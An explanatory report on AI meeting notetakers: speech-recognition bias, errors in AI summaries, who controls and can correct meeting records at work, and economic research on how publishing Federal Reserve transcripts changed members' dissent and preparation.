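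The same pattern appears with dialects. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for speakers of African American English, as reported in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). Mojarad and Tang looked for the causes in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening "test" to "tes'" mainly affected that one word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. More than a third of the utterances come from interviews in the 1960s, so the study is better evidence about causes than about error rates in an office today.

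Gender can add to the effect of dialect. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes an evaluation of four US dialects in which the systems performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

Speech impairments can also lead transcription software to invent phrases. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Whisper had invented whole phrases in about 1% of the clips they tested, and more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. An invented phrase is harder to spot than a garbled one because it usually reads as normal English.

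These differences affect the summary too. If the software garbles one engineer's warning and transcribes her colleague's reassurance perfectly, the summary will probably favor the colleague.

### What summaries omit, invent and overstate

A perfect transcript can still lead to a bad summary. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Microsoft researchers Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models finished transcripts of 20 real meetings and asked questions that a participant might ask. Their system learned which kinds of question the models answered poorly and asked more of them. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or lower on either counted as a failure.

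GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. The system was looking for failures, so these are not average error rates. On five of the transcripts, the full search found failures in 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the researchers chose the types of question at random. Informal product-design meetings caused more failures than parliamentary sessions, where people take turns speaking.

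Overconfident paraphrase, such as turning "we could probably manage May" into "the team committed to May", made up 27.3% of the failures. Unsupported claims about quantity made up 16.9%, and misattributed speech 16.0%. The models also overstated decisions, distorted people's reasons and invented action items. Inventing action items was the distinctive fault of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models in the main test, so a better model may make different errors as well as fewer.

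Khairy and colleagues studied answers to questions, but summaries have similar weaknesses. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), 28 models produced markedly less complete summaries for meetings and screenplays than for other kinds of conversation. Their meeting summaries were also generally the least concise, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In one OSynth meeting about a late chip delivery, the OpenAI system's summary from audio alone described the delay but omitted the outcome, which was that the team would carry on with work that didn't need the chip.

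Summaries seem especially likely to lose dissent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions. On tariff policy, the summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. The gap was about 0.02 on the question of how AI had changed people's lives. Randomly chosen groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

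Many people who felt they were in the minority wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the researchers suggest that models overlook such tentative opinions more easily. Employees who disagree with a manager often speak in the same way. However, summarizing the opinions of a thousand strangers differs from summarizing a meeting of seven, where one objection may take up ten minutes. Human minute-takers also leave out dissent, sometimes because the board has told them to record only decisions. The experiment had no human summaries for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether AI summaries leave out more dissent than human ones.

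A summary can keep a speaker's opinion but drop the doubt they expressed about it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese medical videos, found that shortening transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "I kind of think". More formal expressions of uncertainty were removed less often. If the same happens in English meetings, summaries will include "the evidence is inconclusive" more often than "hmm, I don't know about that", though the second may be the more serious objection.

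A company could check whether its meeting summaries preserve speakers' uncertainty by using a method from *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a paper on medical notes. It would list the statements that speakers marked as uncertain, find those that reappear in the summary, and count how many the summary presents as fact.

Transcripts can obscure irony because they leave out tone of voice. "Great, another reorganization" reads as approval on paper. A language model may recognize the irony from the surrounding conversation, but it has less information than anyone who heard the remark.

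*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) also describes summaries too generic to distinguish between speakers' positions on the same subject. In some cases, the model completed an interrupted sentence with material from other speakers. Someone who began "I'd support this if..." before a colleague cut in could therefore appear to have accepted the colleague's condition.

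### How an early error spreads

In the OSynth meeting about the late chip delivery, Darren Okafor also agreed to deliver the "Arc enclosure stack-up" by Friday. With audio alone, the OpenAI system assigned Ryan to deliver the "odd enclosure power stack-up". Nobody called Ryan was in the meeting. Darren would not find the task under his own name, and the misheard product name means he might not recognize it if he saw it. An assistant that updates other software after a call could then copy the incorrect task into a project tracker.

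Errors can pass from one meeting to the next. The OpenAI system first transcribed "ArcBus", a product name, as "ARC plus". When it could consult its earlier notes, it wrote "Arctus", which looks much more like a real product name. Porada and colleagues attribute such confident mistakes to the system's reliance on its own previous output. The system produced the correct name only when it had a list of the organization's vocabulary.

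Attempts to correct a transcript can also introduce errors. The researchers ran an open-source speech system that got more than half the words wrong, then asked a language model to fix the spelling of technical terms and leave everything else alone. The model deleted about a quarter of the words in an average turn. It correctly changed "P NINETY NINE" to "P99", but in the same passage it dropped "CAN CURRENT WRITES", a garbled version of "concurrent writes", which was part of the problem under discussion. The model did not make such deletions in the much cleaner transcripts from OpenAI and Gemini.

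*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a summarizing model can correct or work around some mistakes in a transcript's words and speaker names. If the transcript has "physical year" in a discussion of budgets, most models will write "fiscal year". They are much less likely to correct a wrong date or a wrong but plausible name, because nothing in the sentence looks odd.

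### Who can notice the error

Someone who attended the meeting may notice that Ryan doesn't exist or that her own objection is missing, but a colleague who was absent has only the text to rely on. According to the Software Finder survey, it is common for people to read about meetings they missed.

To find omissions in a summary, a reader must check it against the transcript. Reading the transcript of an hour of talk takes about 45 minutes at 240 words a minute. If the transcript itself is wrong, the reader needs the audio, which Granola, for example, does not keep. Invented commitments are also hard to spot in the summary alone, because the model writes them as fluently as real ones.

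Errors become harder to check over time. A week after a meeting, a reader can ask the people who were there, but five years later some will have left and the rest may remember it mainly from the summary. This matters if a court then treats the summary as evidence. A reader would also struggle by then to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate alteration.

A second AI model can help check summaries, but it is better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, reports how well models given the transcript could tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for notes with added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with something missing. A specially designed prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged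 6.2% of the clean ones. Medical notes have a more predictable structure than meeting summaries, so omissions from meeting summaries may be even harder to catch.

For now, summaries are best checked by someone who attended the meeting, preferably on the same day. The checker should look first at names, figures, task owners and objections, and ask anyone who disagreed whether the summary states their view correctly.

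## How control of the record changes power at work

Someone who spots a mistake in a meeting summary can do little about it unless she can get the record changed, or at least attach her own version. That depends on how the software and the employer divide five powers: deciding what to record, reading the record, querying all the stored records, correcting them, and using them to judge people. A manager who organizes her team's meetings may have all five powers, while her staff may have only one or two.

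### Who holds each power by default

Microsoft Teams is a useful example because its settings are well documented, though other products may divide control over recording differently. Microsoft's *Manage meeting recording options* has a table of who controls what, with no column for ordinary participants. The company's administrators decide whether anyone can record, whether participants must agree first, and when recordings expire. The organizer can decide whether a meeting records automatically and, with a paid license, who may start a recording.

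Other tools leave the decision to a single user. A junior analyst with Granola on her laptop can transcribe her boss, unless the company or the law forbids it. With Slackbot, the employer enables the feature and each user then activates it, but Barry points out that the other people on the call may not be notified.

Access to the record is more evenly shared in Teams, where everyone in a meeting can open the recording, transcript and AI recap by default, according to Microsoft. An organizer with a paid license can restrict access to the organizers or to presenters she chooses. Anyone she excludes also loses the use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for that meeting. In the spring, Microsoft (2026) began rolling out a change that lets the owner of a recording or transcript give named people access to it while sharing a link to the recap. This makes it easier to pass the record to a manager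 who wasn't in the meeting.

Licensing can also limit who can read the record. Microsoft offers a version of its meeting recap that saves no recording or transcript, and only attendees with a Copilot license can read the summary afterwards. Participants can see whether the organizer has turned the feature on, but they can't change the setting. A company that buys licenses only for managers therefore creates a record that only managers can read, perhaps without anyone intending to.

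Microsoft says Copilot searches only material that the person asking can already open. This protects confidential files, but people of higher rank tend to have access to more material. A manager of eight people may have organized or attended most of the meetings that any of them attended, while each of the eight can search only their own. The manager can therefore search a much larger record, much of which is her staff talking.

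The power to correct the record is usually the least evenly shared. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, the organizer and co-organizers own the transcript file and can edit it, while other participants can typically only view it. For a meeting scheduled from a shared calendar, the owner is often whoever started the call. An owner can fix a wrong name or delete an awkward sentence, but other participants have to ask for changes. If the organizer used the recap that saves no transcript, participants have nothing to check the summary against.

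Managers have the power to judge employees through reviews and promotion recommendations, and they have always drawn on what they saw in meetings. AI recordings and summaries give them far more to draw on.

### What a manager can do with every meeting

A manager used to know what happened in the meetings she attended and what people told her about the others. With a searchable record, she can read what was said in a meeting she skipped, ask for everything an employee has said about deadlines since January, or compare his remarks about a project in March with those in September. Elena Zelencova of the software company Chatim told Barry that transcripts begin to damage trust when managers use them to evaluate performance rather than to get context.

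Someone who spends ten hours a week in meetings and does a fifth of the talking, at 180 words a minute, says about a million words a year. A determined search through that many words would make most people look inconsistent. Even an honest manager can be misled by the record. If she suspects that an employee is careless about dates, she'll ask about missed dates and get a page of quotations about them. The deadlines he met will barely appear, because people didn't hold meetings about them.

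Some of the quotations may not be his, since the systems Porada and colleagues tested named speakers inconsistently across meetings. A comparison over six months could therefore miss many of his remarks and include some of a colleague's.

Software can also turn meetings into scores, such as each person's share of the talking or how positive they sounded. Microsoft (2024) recounts that when the company introduced Copilot internally, its German works council objected because the tool could, if prompted, summarize and rank employees' performance in a meeting. The council's chairman, Carsten Schleicher, described generative AI as a possible means of "performance and behavior control". The council eventually tolerated Copilot under restrictions while it reviewed the product, and Microsoft's engineers worked on its objections.

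In December 2024, Microsoft added a Teams setting that stopped Copilot from answering questions about participants' emotions or the value of their contributions. The setting applied only to users an administrator had selected, and Microsoft's documentation shows that it was off by default, so most managers could still ask such questions. In March 2026, Microsoft extended the block to all users, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026). Copilot now declines to say, for example, who made the most positive contribution to a meeting.

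The block is an improvement, but it covers only one assistant, so a manager who can open the transcript can paste it into another AI model and ask the same question. Microsoft also advises customers to avoid using Copilot in ways that could have serious consequences for someone's access to employment, but this advice works only if the manager follows it.

Employers can also judge people from data about their meetings without reading what they said. People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool* describes a JPMorgan pilot that compares the hours junior bankers report with data from their video calls, keystrokes and scheduled meetings. Each banker gets a weekly report with both figures. The bank says the tool is "about awareness" and that it won't use the figures in performance evaluations, but it could reverse that policy later without collecting new data.

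### What professionals wanted in 2020

For *Recorded Work Meetings and Algorithmic Tools*, Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann asked 50 professionals (24 Americans, 15 Chinese and 11 Germans) how employers should use recorded meetings. They showed the participants a short video about AI meeting tools, then interviewed each for 30 to 60 minutes. The journal version, *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools* (2023), describes five tensions in the answers.

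Participants overwhelmingly wanted people to opt in before anyone recorded them, but they disagreed about whether employees or management should control what happened to the recording afterwards. Some participants, especially Americans, would give up privacy if the company was open about its purposes and employees benefited. A Chinese participant objected that such tools would rob people of "even the one minute of privacy they had left."

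The third tension concerned psychological safety, the sense that people can speak up without punishment or ridicule. Many expected recording to make colleagues less candid, while others hoped AI would detect conflict early or draw out people who rarely spoke.

The fourth was between learning and evaluation. Most participants were more comfortable with tools that coached them than with ones that fed into performance reviews. The fifth was between trust in AI and trust in people. One German participant, who had competed with three colleagues in a leadership program, trusted data more than "politics and the HR people" and thought an AI would have placed him differently. A Chinese manager thought it unfair to mark someone down for being quiet. Another German participant asked what it would mean if software reported that he had talked for 60% of an interview: "was that good or not?"

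These interviews took place in May and June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and some participants were imagining tools they had never used. The American participants recorded roughly 25 to 30% of their meetings, and the Chinese and German participants far fewer. Cardon and colleagues chose early adopters of technology who had held management roles, so the interviews are weak evidence about junior staff, who have less say over how an employer uses a recording. But if people with management experience mostly objected to using recordings for evaluation, junior staff are unlikely to be keener on it.

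Cardon and colleagues recommend a "social contract" approach, in which the employer works out the rules with its employees. German and Chinese participants were more inclined to leave the rules to legislators, regulators and bodies that represent workers, such as works councils, which already have a say in Germany.

### Two experiments with feedback on who talks

Some of the Americans hoped that AI would encourage colleagues who were holding back. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tested a "virtual co-host" designed to do this. They gave 68 students in 12 groups a survival exercise, with a randomly chosen host in each group. In seven groups, the co-host measured how long each person spoke and privately asked the quieter ones whether they had felt able to contribute. If someone reported a problem, it sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times, and sometimes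 privately messaged the person who had talked most.

The advice had little effect. Two of the three talkative participants the researchers interviewed had missed every message. The third considered their own behavior fair, but a quieter member of the same group was deeply frustrated. One host did 68.7% of the talking and finished in about 13 minutes (the median was 28), but recalled asking for people's views before every decision.

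Groups with the co-host nevertheless rated their meetings significantly better on two of four measures. The advice can't explain this, because most participants never received any. In the first five of those groups, the software intervened only twice, once because a participant had typed the wrong answer. The researchers therefore triggered the messages by hand in the last two groups. They suspect a placebo effect, in which people expected an AI system to improve the meeting and rated it accordingly. An employer that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey could easily mistake this effect for a real improvement.

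The chart showed the host how long everyone else had spoken but left out the host's time. The student participants were comfortable with this because they believed the host was responsible for including everyone. But one warned that a boss who disliked you could "use it against you." The students did not face this risk, because their host had no power over them once the exercise ended.

The team's next system put more pressure on the listener. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent called Emily that collects feedback privately after a meeting and passes it on anonymously before the next one. Emily then asks the recipient to set a goal, such as letting others speak, and to recall a time when they fell short of it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure. It relies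 on people's discomfort at not living up to their own values.

In the laboratory, 28 people who already knew one another worked in seven groups on two tasks. They rated the second meeting, which followed the conversation with Emily, higher on four of five aspects of quality. Speaking times also became more balanced, but with only seven groups the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11 in one test and 0.15 in another). The meeting without Emily's coaching always came first, so some of the improvement may reflect practice at working together.

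The field test took place at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi. Ten people completed it, and their ratings of meeting quality did not measurably improve. Only four gave any feedback, and three of them gave only praise. In the laboratory, 20 of the 28 participants gave feedback.

Interviews with nine of the ten suggested several reasons. The consultants hurried through Emily's questions between billable tasks. Questions about inclusion also seemed out of place in a quick call to plan the day. Junior employees saw the appeal of criticizing a superior without a confrontation, but senior employees preferred to give feedback in person and wanted juniors to learn to do the same. The senior employees also wanted to know how credible a complaint was, which is hard to judge without knowing its source.

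Most of the meetings were between two people, typically a project leader and someone working under them, so each would know that any anonymous feedback came from the other.

The field participants got more from Emily as a prompt for reflection. After months of frustration, one senior consultant realized that meetings had been moving too fast for a less experienced colleague and decided to go back to the basics. That was useful, but it left the senior person alone to decide whether to change.

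### When a shared record protects junior staff

When people disagree about what happened in an unrecorded meeting, the senior person's account usually wins. She may have written the follow-up email, and others have reasons not to contradict her. A transcript that everyone can read takes away much of this advantage. If a director repeats a junior designer's idea ten minutes later as her own, the designer can point to both passages. An employee whose supervisor belittles him every week can show six months of examples instead of describing them.

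Employees can also use search to hold their managers to account. An engineer can ask for the dates of every meeting in which her manager promised to hire a second engineer. One American in Cardon and colleagues' study described a company where four to eight longtime colleagues made all the decisions, and wanted software to show how many of other people's ideas that group had adopted. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) mentions a study by Read AI, a notetaker vendor, in which junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings.

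Recording may help most in formal disputes. *On the record* (2026), which the law firm Linklaters wrote for employers, acknowledges that a verbatim record arguably removes disagreements about what people said in a grievance or disciplinary meeting. It also describes a scenario in which two managers stay on a call to discuss a colleague's performance, unaware that the notetaker is still running. The software then sends the transcript to everyone who attended, including the colleague. Linklaters presents this as a legal risk, which it is for the employer, but if the managers were treating the colleague unfairly, the transcript may be her only evidence of it.

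The argument for a shared record is strong, but it depends on employees being able to read the record. If only the manager can open the transcript, the manager can check what was said while the employee has to rely on memory. Employees also need a way to correct errors, which can be more damaging in a transcript than in a colleague's recollection because people may not expect a transcript to be wrong.

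Equal access to transcripts won't help employees if the manager chooses which meetings to record. Managers often make promises in one-to-one meetings, which they usually organize and can choose not to record. Legal caution can have a similar effect. Linklaters suggests that employers consider excluding formal HR meetings from AI transcription and generally keep transcripts for as short a time as possible. Both measures reduce the employer's legal risk, but they may also remove the record an employee would need in a dispute.

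In the EU, the GDPR gives employees some of this access whatever the software's settings. They can request a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected. The employer normally has a month to reply and may withhold material whose disclosure would infringe other people's rights, so these requests are more useful in a formal grievance than in a project meeting the following week.

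### One disputed decision under two access rules

Suppose Nadia, a junior analyst, and her manager Victor join a project call in March from the same conference room. Nadia warns that the data migration won't be ready by June and suggests September. "Keep June," Victor replies. "If it slips, that's on me." Because both voices come through one microphone, the software attributes his last sentence to Nadia. According to the AI summary, the team agreed to launch in June and Nadia took responsibility for the date. The migration slips, and in October Victor writes Nadia's annual review.

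Suppose only managers can access the record, and Victor asks the assistant who took responsibility for the June date. It names Nadia and quotes her as saying, "If it slips, that's on me." He may honestly have forgotten what he said. Nadia remembers the meeting differently, but she has only a seven-month-old memory to set against what appear to be her own words. Without any record, she would at least be disputing only Victor's memory. Her warning is a few lines earlier in the same transcript, but she can't see it and Victor has no reason to look.

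Under equal access, Nadia can read the transcript the next morning, notice the wrong name and tell the group while everyone still remembers. Whether this helps in October depends on how she can correct the transcript. If she can only view the file, her message may be in a chat that the assistant doesn't search, and Victor will still get the wrong name when he asks. If everyone can overwrite the text, nobody will know by October whether to believe it. It would be safer to let her attach a dated note that appears in search results alongside the original words, and a saved recording would settle who spoke.

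Even if Nadia doesn't open the transcript until October, she can still quote her warning from it. It would be odd for someone to argue against a deadline and accept the blame for it a moment later, so a fair reader would at least doubt the label.

Equal access to the record helps Victor too. If Nadia said in an April meeting that the migration was nearly finished, he can find the statement and would be right to quote it in the review.

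He is also still her manager, so quoting his words back to him may harm her more than a poor review would, and she may decide not to do it. The transcript helps her only if someone outside the team can read it and overrule him.

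## What happened when the Federal Reserve's committee learned its words would be published

Keeping a record can also change what people say. The best-documented case is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States. In 1993 its members learned that the public would eventually read what they had said, almost word for word. Economists have since compared meetings from before and after, and found that members disagreed less openly afterward. They also found some evidence that members prepared more.

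### The surprise of October 1993

The committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. All of them speak at its eight meetings a year, though only 12 can vote at any one time. Since the mid-1970s, staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) explains that staff did record over the old tapes, but only after typing nearly verbatim transcripts, copies of which went into the archives.

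Most members found this out around a conference call on October 15, 1993. Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open, and its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was about to appear before the House Banking Committee. Greenspan opposed releasing anything verbatim. He warned that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if members had to worry about their half-formed ideas being published.

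The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. Hansen and colleagues date the formal decision on future transcripts to February 1995, while *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) dates it to February 1994. In practice, members could assume from November 1993 that outsiders would one day read every word.

The move to publishing transcripts comes close to an experiment because it surprised most members and had nothing to do with how well their meetings were going. The Fed had already been releasing minutes, but now outsiders could connect particular words with particular people, as they can when a company replaces minutes with transcripts.

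### Why publication might help or harm

A committee member's future job, or just her standing as an expert, depends on how able outsiders think she is. Economists call these career concerns and derive two effects of publication from them. A discipline effect would lead members to prepare better because others can observe them, and a conformity effect would push them toward the view of the group or its leader.

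The standard model of the discipline effect comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Nobody in it knows for certain how able a worker is, so good results raise other people's estimate of her, and she works harder to produce them. Hansen and colleagues give the condition for her effort as:

g′(a*ₜ) = Σ βˢ × h_ε / (hₜ + s × h_ε), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3, ...

The left side is how much a little more effort would burden her at the level she chooses, a*ₜ. Each further hour burdens her more than the last, so a larger right side means she works harder. β is the weight she gives to the future, hₜ is how precisely outsiders already know her ability, and h_ε is how precisely one period's performance reveals it. Publishing transcripts would raise h_ε.

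Suppose there are two future periods and no discounting (β = 1). For a newcomer with hₜ = 4 and a signal precision of 0.5, the right side is 0.5/4.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.21. If publication raises the precision to 1, the right side rises to 1/5 + 1/6, or 0.37. For a veteran with hₜ = 16, the same change raises the incentive only from 0.06 to 0.11, because outsiders already have a firmer opinion of the veteran and a good or bad performance changes it less.

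This ordering depends on the values chosen. If the precision rises from 10 to 20 instead, the newcomer's incentive grows by 0.16 and the veteran's by 0.25, so a stronger response from newcomers is not the general result that Hansen and colleagues take it to be. With signals that clear, outsiders would soon have known the newcomer's ability anyway. The veteran's proportional increase is larger even in the first example. The first set of values seems closer to the Fed's situation because one member's remarks about inflation probably reveal only a little about her ability, but that is an assumption.

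If able people usually reach the same conclusion, whoever disagrees looks less able, so anyone unsure of her own ability is safer conforming. Someone who knows how good she is may instead exaggerate her disagreement to look confident. Hansen and colleagues expected newcomers to conform more because they are less likely to know their own ability. They quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who thought a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors."

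### Less open disagreement

Formal votes reveal little about disagreement on this committee, because members usually vote with the chairman even when they disagree. The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member spoke in agreement with Chairman Greenspan's proposal. Meade (2005) found that voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate in 11.8% of cases and non-voting members in 19.3%. The non-voting members are all regional presidents, who disagree more often than governors whether or not they have a vote, so the gap may have little to do with voting status.

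In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) analyzed these 72 meetings and found that publication made members more reluctant to dissent. Their 2004 working paper reported that the change affected opinions on both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives simple counts from the same data. The counts cover only voting members and leave out 1993, because it is hard to say who knew what that year.

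| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Dissents in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Meetings with three or more dissents in discussion | 9 | 4 |

The share of dissenting opinions fell from about 15% to 8%. Governors accounted for 12 of the 21 missing dissents, although they had previously voiced far fewer than the presidents.

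A calmer economy is an unlikely explanation for why the committee argued less after 1993. Swank and colleagues found that, if anything, its decisions had become harder. The committee changed the interest rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one, and seven of those ten changes were increases, some of them unwelcome to the Clinton administration. The rate also fell outside the range given by standard rules of thumb more often. But Greenspan's authority may have grown during those years, and a simple count can't separate that from the effect of publication.

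Iaryczower and colleagues examined a much longer period, from 1970 to 2008, with 347 meetings, 102 members and 5,570 recommendations. They counted a member as disagreeing if her preferred rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. When deliberations were secret, governors disagreed 29% of the time. After adjusting for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds, the researchers estimate that publication reduced governors' disagreement by about ten percentage points and presidents' by much less.

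Fehrler and Hughes tested transparency in a laboratory, and Hansen and colleagues cite the results as experimental evidence of conformity. This evidence is useful because experimenters can change who sees a discussion while holding everything else constant, which nobody could do at the Fed.

### How newcomers reacted

Hansen and colleagues also looked for a possible benefit of publication, the discipline effect, in which members prepare better. To distinguish it from conformity, they separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, often after weeks of gathering information. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Better preparation should appear mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

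The study followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 for four years on either side of the change. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers. They seem to have arrived with longer prepared remarks and responded to one another less.

Woolley and Gardner also analyzed the transcripts by computer and found fewer speakers per 100 words during the same years. Neither study's counts show that the reasoning got worse. A member who reads a long statement may give better reasons than one who interrupts, though her colleagues get fewer chances to question them.

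Some of the change could also come from changes in the economy or from editing. After 1993, the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings because editing and economic news should affect both groups in much the same way. They measured experience as years in the Federal Reserve system, including any before a member joined the committee.

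The table shows how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average level before publication.

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers spoken | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Separate statements | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |

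The researchers also used software to sort the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics and measure what each member talked about. In the economic discussion, newcomers raised topics that differed more from their colleagues'. In the policy discussion, they kept to fewer topics and, on one of three measures, their topics were more like their colleagues'. These results fit the idea that newcomers prepared more but took fewer risks once Greenspan had stated his view.

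The direct evidence that newcomers dissented less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used Meade's coding to estimate, from the topics a member discussed, how likely she was to dissent. By this estimate, newcomers became 3.5% more likely than veterans not to dissent. The result was not statistically significant when the software used 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant difference in the coded dissents themselves. The sharp drop in newcomers' questions is better evidence that they became more careful.

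Some of the evidence for preparation is also questionable. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant occurred. After this false date, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5% relative to veterans', almost exactly as much as after the real change. This estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it makes the 48% in the table hard to rely on. The share of time spent on data is more convincing because it rose after the real change but not after the false date.

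Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring members' influence with a method similar to Google's original ranking of web pages. A member counted as influential if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talked about the topics she had raised. Newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose relative to veterans' by between 0.8% and 5.5%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by between 1.6% and 12.4%. The researchers conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

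That conclusion relies heavily on the influence measure. A colleague may take up a newcomer's topic to reject her argument. A newcomer who keeps to topics everyone discusses could also appear influential, because the others will probably discuss them again next time. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

### Better recommendations, according to a model

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether the recommendations improved. In their model, the right policy is to loosen if the economy is weak and to tighten if it is booming. Each member has imperfect information about the state of the economy, a leaning toward higher or lower rates, and some concern for her reputation. Outsiders see only the committee's decision under secrecy, but they see what each member recommended under publication.

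The researchers estimated these characteristics from how members behaved under both arrangements. They then calculated how often members would have made the correct recommendation under each arrangement if it had applied throughout 1970 to 2008. Publication did better in recessions and over the whole period, counting both kinds of mistake equally, while secrecy did better in booms.

The main reason in the model is that members hide their biases. Suppose a regional president nearly always wants higher rates. If only the committee's decision is public, outsiders cannot tell how much she contributed to it. Once they can read her recommendation, a habitual call for higher rates makes her look less like an impartial expert, so she moves toward what such an expert would say. Members who favor low rates move the other way. Some disagreement disappears, but in the model much of it came from fixed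 preferences rather than useful information.

The model's estimates show almost no conformity for the sake of reputation under secrecy. Under publication, it increased among governors but fell among presidents, who had local audiences to consider. Presidents were more likely to support lower interest rates when unemployment in their region rose relative to the national rate, but this response was clear only after publication. In simulations, larger differences between regions caused more mistakes under publication but had no effect under secrecy. A department head who expects her own staff to read the transcript might similarly argue for the department's interests more than she would in private.

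To judge which recommendations were "correct", the researchers use forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations to infer whether the economy needed looser or tighter policy. They do not check the recommendations against later inflation and employment. The model correctly predicts about 70% of individual recommendations, which leaves plenty of behavior unexplained. Someone who considers inflation much worse than recession could prefer secrecy given the same results.

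The model also leaves out effort. Iaryczower and colleagues argue that members have large staffs and already take monetary policy seriously, so publication would not make them work much harder. Hansen and colleagues think extra preparation was the main benefit. Both groups judge publication favorably overall but disagree about why, so neither study does much to confirm the other.

### Moving the debate to an earlier meeting

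All these studies rely on what people said in the official meeting. Swank and colleagues suggest that the real debate may have moved elsewhere, and they built a model to show why.

Three members must decide whether to change the interest rate, and each has formed a view for or against. Able members always judge correctly and the others are right half the time, but no member knows which kind she is. Suppose half of all members are able. If outsiders see all three agree, their estimate of the chance that each member is able rises from 50% to 64%. If two agree and one differs, the estimate stays at 50% for the two and falls to 17% for the third.

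Members are therefore worse off when they are alone in their view, and two of them can avoid this risk by talking beforehand. If they agree in private, they lose nothing. If they disagree, they can choose one view and both present it in the meeting, so outsiders never see the split. In the model, the two are governors, who work in the same building, and the third is a regional president who is too far away to join them.

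The drawback is that the governors may decide without information that the president has. Suppose a rate change is right whenever at least two of the three favor it, and one governor and the president do but the other governor does not. If the governors care enough about their reputations, they may hide their disagreement by both opposing the change, and the committee then presents a united front but makes the wrong decision. Secrecy also has a drawback in the model. When a change is justified only if all three favor it, outsiders take a change as a sign that everyone agreed, which tempts the committee to make one on weaker evidence.

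Greenspan had told Congress that publication would encourage one-on-one discussions beforehand, with "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such talks. Greenspan at first visited governors individually in the week before a meeting, and later used a board meeting the day before. Meyer found "a much truer give-and-take" there than in the prepared presentations of the official meeting. The regional presidents did not take part.

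Meyer's account shows that pre-meetings happened, but he joined three years after the change, so it can't show that publication caused them. The pattern of dissent is better evidence. After 1993, governors, who could meet beforehand, voiced 71% fewer dissents, while the voting presidents voiced 29% fewer. But governors could also have become more cautious for other reasons, which would produce the same counts.

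Swank and colleagues also argue that members' statements came to match their votes, because the number of voiced dissents followed by a vote for Greenspan's proposal fell from 27 to 16. But as a share of all voiced dissents, these cases rose slightly, from 56% to 59%, so the drop adds nothing to the evidence for pre-meetings.

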